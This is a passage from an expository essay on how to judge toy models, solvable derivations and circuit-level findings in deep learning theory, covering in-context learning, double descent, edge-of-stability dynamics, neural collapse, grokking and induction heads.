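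The argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Gradient descent could also be sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, so Shen and colleagues tested two common variants. LLaMA-7B was still more sensitive to order when the examples were in the prompt than when it was trained on them.

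Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it (training it further) on the same one to eight examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap, so a low overlap is weak evidence that prompting works by a different process. They also could not search every part of the network for a small inner model, so they fine-tuned only the whole model and a few likely parts. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", which seems right for a version limited to some tasks or some parts of the network. A universal version covering every pretrained model and every task looks very unlikely.

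More recent experiments challenge the toy model without involving language. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained full 12-layer transformers on prompts drawn from straight lines and other polynomials, with coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.04 when they doubled the range, and 27 when they made it ten times as wide. Ordinary least squares, the standard formula for fitting a line, stayed exact.

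This fits the proposal badly. When gradient descent fits a linear rule starting from zero, its predictions are proportional to the yᵢ in the prompt, so making the coefficients ten times as large would multiply its squared error by 100, whatever the number of steps. The transformer's error grew by a factor of about three million. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also reports that a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent on unfamiliar targets.

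Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two features of full transformers. Normalisation just before the output limits the size of the predictions, and attention can concentrate on a few of the examples. Retraining without the final normalisation removed the limit, but errors still grew sharply. These models learned from regression prompts, so the results can't establish how language models work, but they show that the account fails even on the toy model's own task when the transformer includes the components the toy model leaves out.

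Another account of in-context learning based on small models has had similar trouble. Research on transformers with one to three layers credited the ability to induction heads, units of attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt depended mainly on a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. Both kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the gap widened with size. The findings differ partly because the studies used different measures. The earlier research used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and induction heads do matter more for that in the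 larger models. Yin and Steinhardt did not test gradient descent, so we can't tell from their result whether function-vector heads do anything like it.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory of in-context learning as unsettled even for the kinds of function on which researchers report success.

### Can a toy model explain anything?

Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, in *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), distinguish toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the solar system with only one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so a physicist can work out how much the missing planets matter. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that such a model can, under certain conditions, help us understand how a phenomenon actually arises, while important examples of models that stand alone are best read as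 showing how it could arise. Schelling's model of segregation stands alone, and so do most toy models in deep learning, because the field does not yet have a well-confirmed general theory. Linear attention is less clear, because it is a real transformer layer with one operation removed, but no accepted theory predicted how much the removal would matter.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), defend models that barely resemble their targets. One of their examples is a simulated gas whose particles hop between points on a grid and collide by simple rules. No real fluid is like this, yet on a large scale the simulated gas flows as real fluids do. Batterman and Rice think this resemblance explains nothing without a demonstration that a whole class of systems must flow in the same way, however much their small-scale details differ. Marc Lange, who also thinks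 that reproducing the flow isn't enough, replied in 2015 that their account risks becoming the view they reject, on which the features shared by the model and the fluid explain the flow.

The best argument for toy models is that if an effect persists when a detail is removed, it doesn't depend on that detail. The grokking simulation has no layers, no arithmetic and no randomness during training, so a long delay before generalisation doesn't require any of them. With only a few equations, this refutes any theory on which grokking always needs random wandering among solutions. Taking one trained network apart could not have shown this as easily. Toy models can also help answer Thompson's question of why an effect occurs in many different systems.

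But this argument assumes that the toy model and the network show the same effect for the same reason. Houses can burn down without faulty wiring, but faulty wiring may still have caused a particular fire. To show that a detail is irrelevant to the original system, someone has to remove it there, or restore it to the toy model, and find that nothing important changes. Linear attention does badly on this test, because the single layer failed outside its training range in the same way as gradient descent, while full transformers failed quite differently.

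### Checks for transfer from toy to network

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) recommends working out what signature an idea from a simple setting would leave in a modern network, then designing an experiment to detect it. The experiment should vary whatever is supposed to change the signature and include controls that are supposed to leave it unchanged. This suggests four checks for a toy model.

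**Removing each ingredient** from the toy model is easy and shows which ones the reproduction doesn't need, but removing it from the real network is more informative. For example, some networks grok without weight decay, so the weight penalty in the simulation is at most one way of favouring efficient circuits.

One test of a reproduction is whether the real network shows the same internal changes as the simulation. In the simulation, strength passes from one table to the other while the total size of the weights falls. Varma and colleagues looked for this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weights were at their largest. By step 1,500 the weights had shrunk, and the generalising circuit contributed more to the right answer than the memorising one. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised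 well by step 6,000.

The shrinking weights alone would prove little, because we would also expect them if the rival account were true and weight decay slowly brought large weights into a range where networks generalise. The shift from one circuit to the other is more specific evidence, but Varma and colleagues had to measure it indirectly, and they warn that their method tends to overstate the generalising circuit.

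A signature also needs a control in which it should be absent. Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal activity in much the same way as fine-tuning does. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On one measure of similarity, the untrained models scored slightly higher overall (for example, 0.09 against 0.05 on one dataset). On another, the trained model scored higher on three of five datasets. These results undermine the claim that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the whole model, but they don't test the idea of a small inner model, as Deutch and colleagues make clear.

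One way to test a toy model's explanation is to vary the proposed ingredient in the full system. If efficiency drives grokking, changing it in a real network should change the outcome. Varma and colleagues changed it by varying the size of the training set, since memorising more examples takes larger weights while a general rule does not, and they used the idea to predict new behaviour. There is less support for the role of speed. They cite evidence that the generalising circuit keeps strengthening long after training accuracy is perfect, but showing that its slow learning causes the delay would require speeding it up and seeing the delay shrink.

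**Judging a reproduction includes checking how many other toy models give the same curve.** For in-context learning, many do. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small trained transformers that mainly use a direct formula for least squares, with no gradient steps. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct attention weights that imitate a reinforcement learning method when the prompt includes scores for earlier answers, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In the experiments in *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning behaves both like gradient descent and like a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

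A description can be so flexible that it fits everything. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the block's weights. Adding the prompt's tokens one by one gives a series of such changes, which they write as steps of gradient descent. But they point out that any series of changes can be written this way. For any change C, one can choose a loss whose gradient is −C/η, so that a gradient step with learning rate η produces C. Their result holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights. The description is therefore informative only if it specifies which loss the steps reduce. They derive the ordinary squared error only for specially chosen linear-attention weights. For standard attention, they rely on experiments that compare the changes with fine-tuning.

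When several toy models fit the same result, researchers have to find cases where the models' predictions differ. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) does this for seven theories of which tasks transformers can solve, and finds that none fully captures the behaviour of either small transformers trained on one task or large language models. One reason is that current theory does not account for the effects of how a network represents each token's position. The method used strongly affects success on inputs longer than those in training, and different tasks need different methods.

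## Judging a derivation in a solvable setting

A formula covers all the settings at once, unlike a simulation, which shows what happens only at the settings somebody tried. One can therefore use a formula to find out which assumptions an effect needs, by setting a term to zero and seeing what is left, and how the effect's size depends on each quantity. Varma and colleagues would have to rerun their simulation with many starting values to find out how slowly the generalising table must start for the simulation to grok.

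A setting simple enough to solve may leave out whatever causes the effect in a real network. It helps to ask which assumption produces the effect, whether that assumption holds in the real network, and whether the formula matches the measured values or only the shape of their curve.

### Double descent from a formula

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived the test error of linear regression when the numbers of parameters and training examples are both large. In their simplest case, each of n examples has p features, which are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The value to be predicted is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The squares of the weights add up to r², which measures signal strength, and the noise has variance s².

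Once p exceeds n, the method picks the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, as in Curth and colleagues' regression experiment. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps, which is one reason to think the result is relevant to neural networks.

Let g be p/n, the number of parameters per training example. The excess risk is the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free answer on new inputs. As n and p grow with g fixed, it approaches

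s² × g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

r² × (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g is above 1

The r² term comes from signal that the method misses. With n examples, the data determine only n of the p directions in which the coefficients can vary, so the method misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal on average. The s² terms come from noise in the training answers. Near g = 1, the method has barely enough parameters to fit the noise, and fitting it requires very large coefficients. With more parameters, the method can spread the same fit over many small coefficients, so the noise adds less error.

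For a signal of r² = 5 and noise of s² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The curve has both the peak and the second descent. Curth and colleagues' objection to the horizontal axis changes how to read the curve, but the formula is still correct. If we set the noise variance s² to zero, the peak disappears, and the excess risk is zero up to g = 1 and then climbs steadily. In this setting, noise produces the peak, and doubling the noise variance doubles the excess risk below g = 1.

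The formula also gives the limits of the second descent. With these values, the excess risk beyond the peak is lowest at g = 1.8 and then rises towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, the excess risk keeps falling beyond the peak but never gets below that error.

Some assumptions matter very little. The features don't have to be normally distributed, because the theorem assumes only that they are independent, have a given mean and variance, and satisfy a condition that rules out very extreme values. Hastie and colleagues also passed the inputs through one layer of a network with random weights. For a certain class of activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit), the limiting risk was the same as for normally distributed features.

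### Why the largest models do best

Double descent attracts attention largely because very large networks often do better than smaller ones, but the table doesn't show this. The excess risk is 4.6 with ten parameters per example, 1 with half a parameter per example, and even lower for smaller models.

The reason is that the setting keeps the signal r² the same however many features there are, and assumes that even a small model has every feature that matters. In practice, a small model usually lacks some of them. Hastie and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

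In one version, the model has only some of the relevant features, and adding more captures more of the signal. Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), with the same signal and noise as before. Their formula then implies that no model with fewer parameters than examples beats predicting zero. The excess risk is lowest, at about 4.6, with a little over five parameters per example, and rises again beyond that. The missing features also act as noise, so the excess risk has a peak even when s² is zero.

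In the other version, a few hidden variables determine both the answers and the features. Each feature is a noisy measurement of those variables, so adding features averages out the noise. For natural settings, the risk falls throughout g > 1 and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters. This is the pattern people report in neural networks, but deriving it required an extra assumption about the data.

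The same assumption changes the advice about regularisation. Ridge regression penalises the squared coefficients, much like weight decay. With independent features and the best penalty, it beats the unpenalised method at every g and signal strength. In the hidden-variable version, the best penalty shrinks to zero once the model is large enough. Anyone who says theory has "derived double descent" should therefore specify whether they mean the peak, the second descent or the advantage of the largest models.

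### Features that the network has to learn

All these versions of regression take the features as given, but a neural network learns its features during training. The difference hardly matters if the network's weights barely move from their starting values. Its output is then approximately linear in the weight changes, so training it amounts to regression with fixed features. Theorists call this lazy training.

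Hastie and colleagues say that the concrete link to neural networks holds only in this regime, and that learning the features could significantly change the results. Simon and colleagues say that linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a task needs because they leave out feature learning.

An experimenter can check which regime a network is in by recording how far its weights or hidden activations move during training. Simon and colleagues repeat a demonstration in which a small network learns to imitate another one. When the small network's output is multiplied by 30, its weights hardly move even though the loss falls. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grow and line up with those of the network it imitates. The loss falls in much the same way in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the weights or hidden activations move a lot, the regression formula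 is at best an analogy for that network.

### A threshold that predicts too much

On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η × curvature. This calculation gives the right curvature threshold for the edge of stability, 2/η, but it also implies that training should diverge above that threshold.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely and the loss rose, just as on a quadratic. But the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillations shrank, and training continued. This recovery can't be derived from a quadratic approximation, which falsely treats the curvature as constant.

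Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, replaced it by including the next term in the approximation of the loss. A valley whose curvature S depends on the position z along its floor shows what this term does. Being a distance x up the side adds ½S(z)x² to the loss. The slope of this added loss along the valley is ½x² times the rate at which S changes with z, so each step of gradient descent also moves towards where S is smaller. Because x is squared, bounces to the left and right have the same effect.

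Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. In simplified form, the equations are

next x = −(1 + ηy) × x

next y = y + η × (α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the bouncing lowers it. Together they produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα at each step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and x grows exponentially.
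3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the bouncing outweighs the rise and the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle begins again.

After a change of variables, these become equations that ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. At the balance point, the sharpness is exactly 2/η and the bounce has size √(2α/β), so if training raised the sharpness four times as strongly, the bounce would be twice as large. Damian and colleagues also show that, apart from the bouncing, gradient descent approximately follows the path it would take if the sharpness could not exceed 2/η. The loss falls steadily along that path, which explains why it falls in the long run despite the spikes.

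To test the equations, they trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network on 5,000 images, and a two-layer transformer on sentences. The full version closely tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. They also measured whether their assumptions held in these networks. In some other runs, especially with a logistic loss, the new term did not change slowly as assumed, and a more general version of the equations was needed.

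Unlike the regression, Damian and colleagues' derivation keeps the real network and approximates its loss near the current weights, so α and β are measured from the network. Given those measurements, the theory predicts how the loss and the sharpness will behave. Nobody can yet calculate α and β from the architecture and the data.

### Averaging out the bounces

The proof in Damian and colleagues covers a limited stretch of training with only one unstable direction. Usually several directions become unstable, and their oscillations affect one another in ways that are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by following the average position of the weights instead of every bounce. With one unstable direction, the average changes at the rate

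−η × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

where σ² is the variance of the bouncing. They call the resulting path the central flow. To find σ², they require the sharpness to stay at 2/η. The only value that does this is 2α/β, the square of the bounce size at the balance point in the earlier equations. The central flow therefore doesn't explain by itself why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, because it takes that from experiments. It derives how widely the weights oscillate and where they go in the long run.

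Cohen and colleagues tested this on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, with two kinds of loss. They ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same initial weights. The two generally stayed close, while a version that left out the oscillations drifted much further away. The central flow also predicted the average training loss and the variance of the oscillations in each unstable direction. It uses only the variance of the oscillations, so its success implies that their exact sequence hardly affects where training goes in the long run.

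The match has limits, and Cohen and colleagues list them:

- It gets worse as the learning rate rises. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges, which never happens in the central flow.
- It is often poor for networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. When they gradually changed a smooth activation function into ReLU, the accuracy declined.
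- It is usually better with squared error than with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.
- It applies only to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, without momentum. Practical training uses small random batches.

The tests also used small networks, because calculating the flow takes a lot of compute, and the derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow more systematically, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. It also extended the self-stabilisation equations to several unstable directions.

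Closer measurement shows small errors in the central flow. It holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in the experiments in *Edge Flow* (2026) the real sharpness overshoots this value at first, and settles somewhat above it once several directions are unstable. The paper's model reproduces the overshoot and part of the remaining gap. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives a two-variable loss on which a rival model tracks gradient descent precisely, while the central flow follows the boundary where the sharpness equals 2/η. The models differ in the details of the path, but all of them include the force that pushes training towards flatter regions.

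### The unexplained rise in sharpness

The cycle depends on α being positive. If training didn't first raise the sharpness, the sharpness would never reach 2/η and there would be nothing to stabilise. Damian and colleagues assume this earlier rise, called progressive sharpening, rather than derive it. They discuss it under the heading "The Mystery of Progressive Sharpening", and Cohen and colleagues also describe it as theoretically unexplained.

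In April 2026, Simon and colleagues reported that theorists had proved the rise in curvature occurs in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. A quantitative explanation suitable for realistic nonlinear networks was still missing. They list as an open question why curvature tends to rise when nothing limits it and whether particular properties of the architecture or the data are responsible.

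A network with two weights shows how the rise can happen in the linear case. Suppose the output is a × b, the target is 4, and the loss is ½(ab − 4)². If both weights start at 0.5 and the steps are tiny, they grow together until each equals 2. The sharpness starts at 3.75, falls to 2, then rises to 8. At the end it equals a² + b², so fitting a larger target requires larger weights and produces a sharper minimum.

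*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) reports a similar relation for two-layer linear networks. As training progresses, the sharpness comes close to the sum of the squares of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The paper attributes the early fall in sharpness to shrinking weights. In the two-weight example, however, the weights grow throughout, and the early fall comes from the shrinking error. Because either cause can produce a curve that falls and then rises, matching that shape is weak evidence for either one.

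Proofs for nonlinear networks still cover only narrow cases. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of one tiny network rises past 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The theorem requires η to be at least 0.9 and the initial weights to lie in a small range. It also covers only a stretch of training in which no ReLU switches on or off, so the nonlinearity that makes real networks hard to analyse contributes little to the rise.

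A theory that calculated α from the architecture and the data would have to reproduce several experimental findings. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), sharpness rises more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. The paper leaves out network width because the evidence on it conflicts. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the rise doesn't appear if the learning rate is so high that sharpness settles below its initial value.

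The claim that the edge of stability has been explained is therefore fair for the plateau in full-batch training but not for the whole sharpness curve, because the theory of the plateau takes the rise in sharpness as an input.

### Neural collapse without any inputs

Neural collapse occurs in a classifier's last hidden layer at the end of training. The features of all the training examples in a class gather tightly around the class average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Measured from their common centre, any two averages are 120 degrees apart when there are three classes and about 96 degrees apart when there are ten. Simon and colleagues write that later theory has explained this arrangement as the lowest-energy one for a network with cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay.

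Much of that theory treats the last-layer features as free variables. The optimiser can set the feature vector for each training example to any value, rather than the model computing it from the image. A small penalty on the size of the features stands in for weight decay in the earlier layers.

With this assumption, a short argument shows that each class must collapse to a point. Starting from any solution, we can keep the last layer fixed and move every example in a class to the class average. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the features, so its value at the average is no higher than the average of its values at the separate points. The penalty on squared size gets strictly smaller unless the points already coincided. The best solution must therefore put all the examples in a class at the same point. If the classes are the same size, a longer argument shows that the points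 must also spread out evenly.

The argument doesn't use the images, so it would work just as well if someone shuffled the labels and made each class a random mixture of cats, ships and lorries. Treating the features as free variables removes the inputs, the earlier layers and any difficulty in telling the classes apart. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) acknowledges that the features exist only for the training set, and that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

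This is partly a strength because, if the derivation is right, collapse on the training data doesn't depend on the images as long as the network is flexible enough to put each example anywhere. But it also means the derivation can't show whether collapse helps a network classify new images. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) notes a controversy over whether collapse makes networks more robust to corrupted data.

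Treating the features as free also changes how training proceeds. In a real network, a weight in an early layer affects the features of every example, so the optimiser can't adjust one example's features independently. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) notes that training free features is not equivalent to training a network, and analyses the network itself. It proves that the examples in each class cluster together if the loss and its gradient are small enough and certain other conditions hold. It also shows that training can achieve this for some kinds of data with well-separated classes. The result therefore depends again on assumptions about the data, and it covers the clustering within classes but not the even spacing between them.

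*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the other half of the argument, about the best possible solution, to two widely used architectures. These are much more realistic than free features, but knowing the best solution isn't enough to conclude that gradient descent will find it.

### When the numbers match

Getting the right numbers is a harder test for a formula than getting the right shape, but how much harder depends on where the numbers come from. The angle of 96 degrees in neural collapse follows from the symmetry between ten equal classes. Any process that reached the most symmetrical arrangement would produce it, so a match is little evidence of how training got there. A match with the variance of the oscillations in the central flow is more informative, because the variance changes throughout training and differs between directions,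 and Cohen and colleagues didn't fit the predicted variance to the oscillations they compared it with.

A match can also depend on the number of examples and parameters. The regression formula is exact only when both are infinite. For finite numbers, Hastie and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/7), where n is the number of examples, provided that g is not too close to 1. Making that bound ten times smaller takes ten million times as many examples. They expect the true error to shrink like 1/√n, so that the same reduction would take only a hundred times as many, but they haven't proved this rate for this method.

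Many theorists assume that a large neural network approximates an infinite one, in the way that a fine grid approximates a smooth surface. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They also say that a benefit from finite size that no other method could provide would refute it.

Even a theory that works at infinite size may predict only the shape of the test loss curve. Linearised networks produce both double descent and power-law scaling of test loss, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

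## Judging a mechanism found inside a network

A derivation shows what must happen under its assumptions, but a trained network may produce the same result in another way. To give a how-actually explanation, researchers have to find the parts of the network that do the work. They usually proceed in three steps:

1. Propose a set of parts and the algorithm that those parts carry out.
2. Intervene on those parts, and separately on everything else, while the network runs.
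3. Measure how much of the behaviour survives.

If the circuit is necessary, disabling it should destroy the behaviour, and if it is sufficient, the behaviour should survive when everything else is disabled. The algorithm that the circuit is thought to carry out needs a separate test, because researchers could find the right parts and still be wrong about what those parts do. If one part is supposed to hold an intermediate result, replacing that result with the one from another input should change the final answer exactly as the algorithm implies.

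### Choosing an intervention

Researchers can disable a neuron in several ways, which sometimes give opposite results. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resampling substitutes the value from some other input, while patching substitutes the value from an input the researcher picked for a reason.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions that asked it to choose between two cities as the capital. Setting these neurons to zero cut the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to ten new ones, so by the usual checks these neurons looked like a circuit for recalling capitals.

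But when Yavuz set the neurons to the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model depends on, but there was no sign that it had removed information about any particular country.

### Modular addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm used by a network that grokked. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly but did well on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

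The algorithm places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, one adds 270 and 150 degrees to get 420, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

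sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

In the clock example, A has cosine 0 and sine −1, and B has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give the total a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, so its angle is 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The answer 2 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 o'clock score 0.87, and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

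With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be about 3 degrees apart and would score 0.998, so the right answer would barely win. This network uses five circles at once. Adding 1 moves the position by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113, depending on the circle, and Nanda and colleagues call these numbers the key frequencies. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another. If all five count equally, an answer that is too high by 8 scores as follows:

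| Key frequency | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Much of the evidence comes from inspecting the network. When Nanda and colleagues broke its input weights down into waves, only six of 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn the activity of its 512 neurons into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Along each of the ten matching directions, the cosine or sine of the total angle explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

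They then removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss.

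Nanda and colleagues stress that several of their ablations improved the network, but the percentages exaggerate how much this matters. One ablation cut the loss by 70 per cent, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, in a network that was already almost perfect. The collapse in performance when they removed ten directions is much better evidence for the mechanism.

### What the circuit explains about grokking

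Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss after removing all but the key frequencies from the scores, so it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to answer questions by itself. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies and survive this removal, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

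| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore forming for thousands of epochs while the test loss stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to the last stage, in which weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. This is strong evidence about what the network computes, and it shows that the jump in test performance was the end of a gradual process.

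Knowing every step of the rotation algorithm doesn't explain why the circuit took 8,000 epochs to form, or why memorisation came first. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking and that their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, but they learned this by retraining networks, not by studying the circuit. Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency addresses the delay, but it takes the trigonometric circuit as given. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the transition will happen. Both of their progress measures use the key frequencies, which they identified in the finished network.

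### A paper that grades its own evidence

Researchers can rarely account for every weight in larger networks, and few say clearly how much this weakens their case. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) are an exception. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size, and graded the evidence separately for small and large models.

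An induction head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which writes into each token some information about the token before it. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, the model will predict "Dursley" when it next reaches "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues saw this on the first page of a Harry Potter novel. Once induction heads had formed, their model became better at completing repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

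Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in the same short window in which in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models formed no induction heads and improved little. This was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the architecture to let a head match on the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The researchers also disabled individual heads in small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

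Most transformers also have MLP layers, in which ordinary neurons process each token separately. In-context learning can then come from interactions between the two kinds of layer, which are harder to trace. Olsson and colleagues graded their best evidence like this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
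| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots from their training. It also notes that something else might have caused both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning that happens at the same time. For example, a model might learn at that point to combine information across layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with many other mechanisms. The paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". That seems generous, but the paper's table of evidence lets readers judge for themselves.

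Later experiments filled in part of the right-hand column. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of disabling every induction head in three language models that were predicting artificial sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. But Yin and Steinhardt found that a different kind of head matters more when the prompt contains worked examples of a task. It is now well established that induction heads help models of a few billion parameters to continue patterns in a text, but whether they produce "most" in-context learning depends on how one defines it.

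As with grokking, we can know the mechanism without knowing when it will emerge in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this timing and reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

### Two algorithms for the same network

Two teams can find different mechanisms even in a tiny network with a fully understood task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

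Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements, and concluded that they use a general version of the rotation algorithm:

1. Turn each rearrangement into a matrix. These matrices have the property that multiplying those for a and b gives the matrix for the combination of a and b.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
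3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the matrices then cancel.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the sum in the third step is twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found. In the main network, two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores for all 120 answers. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the remainder, the loss did not change. They also reported extracting the product matrices from the neurons' activity.

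Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, with the same value for every rearrangement in a set called a coset. One coset contains all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

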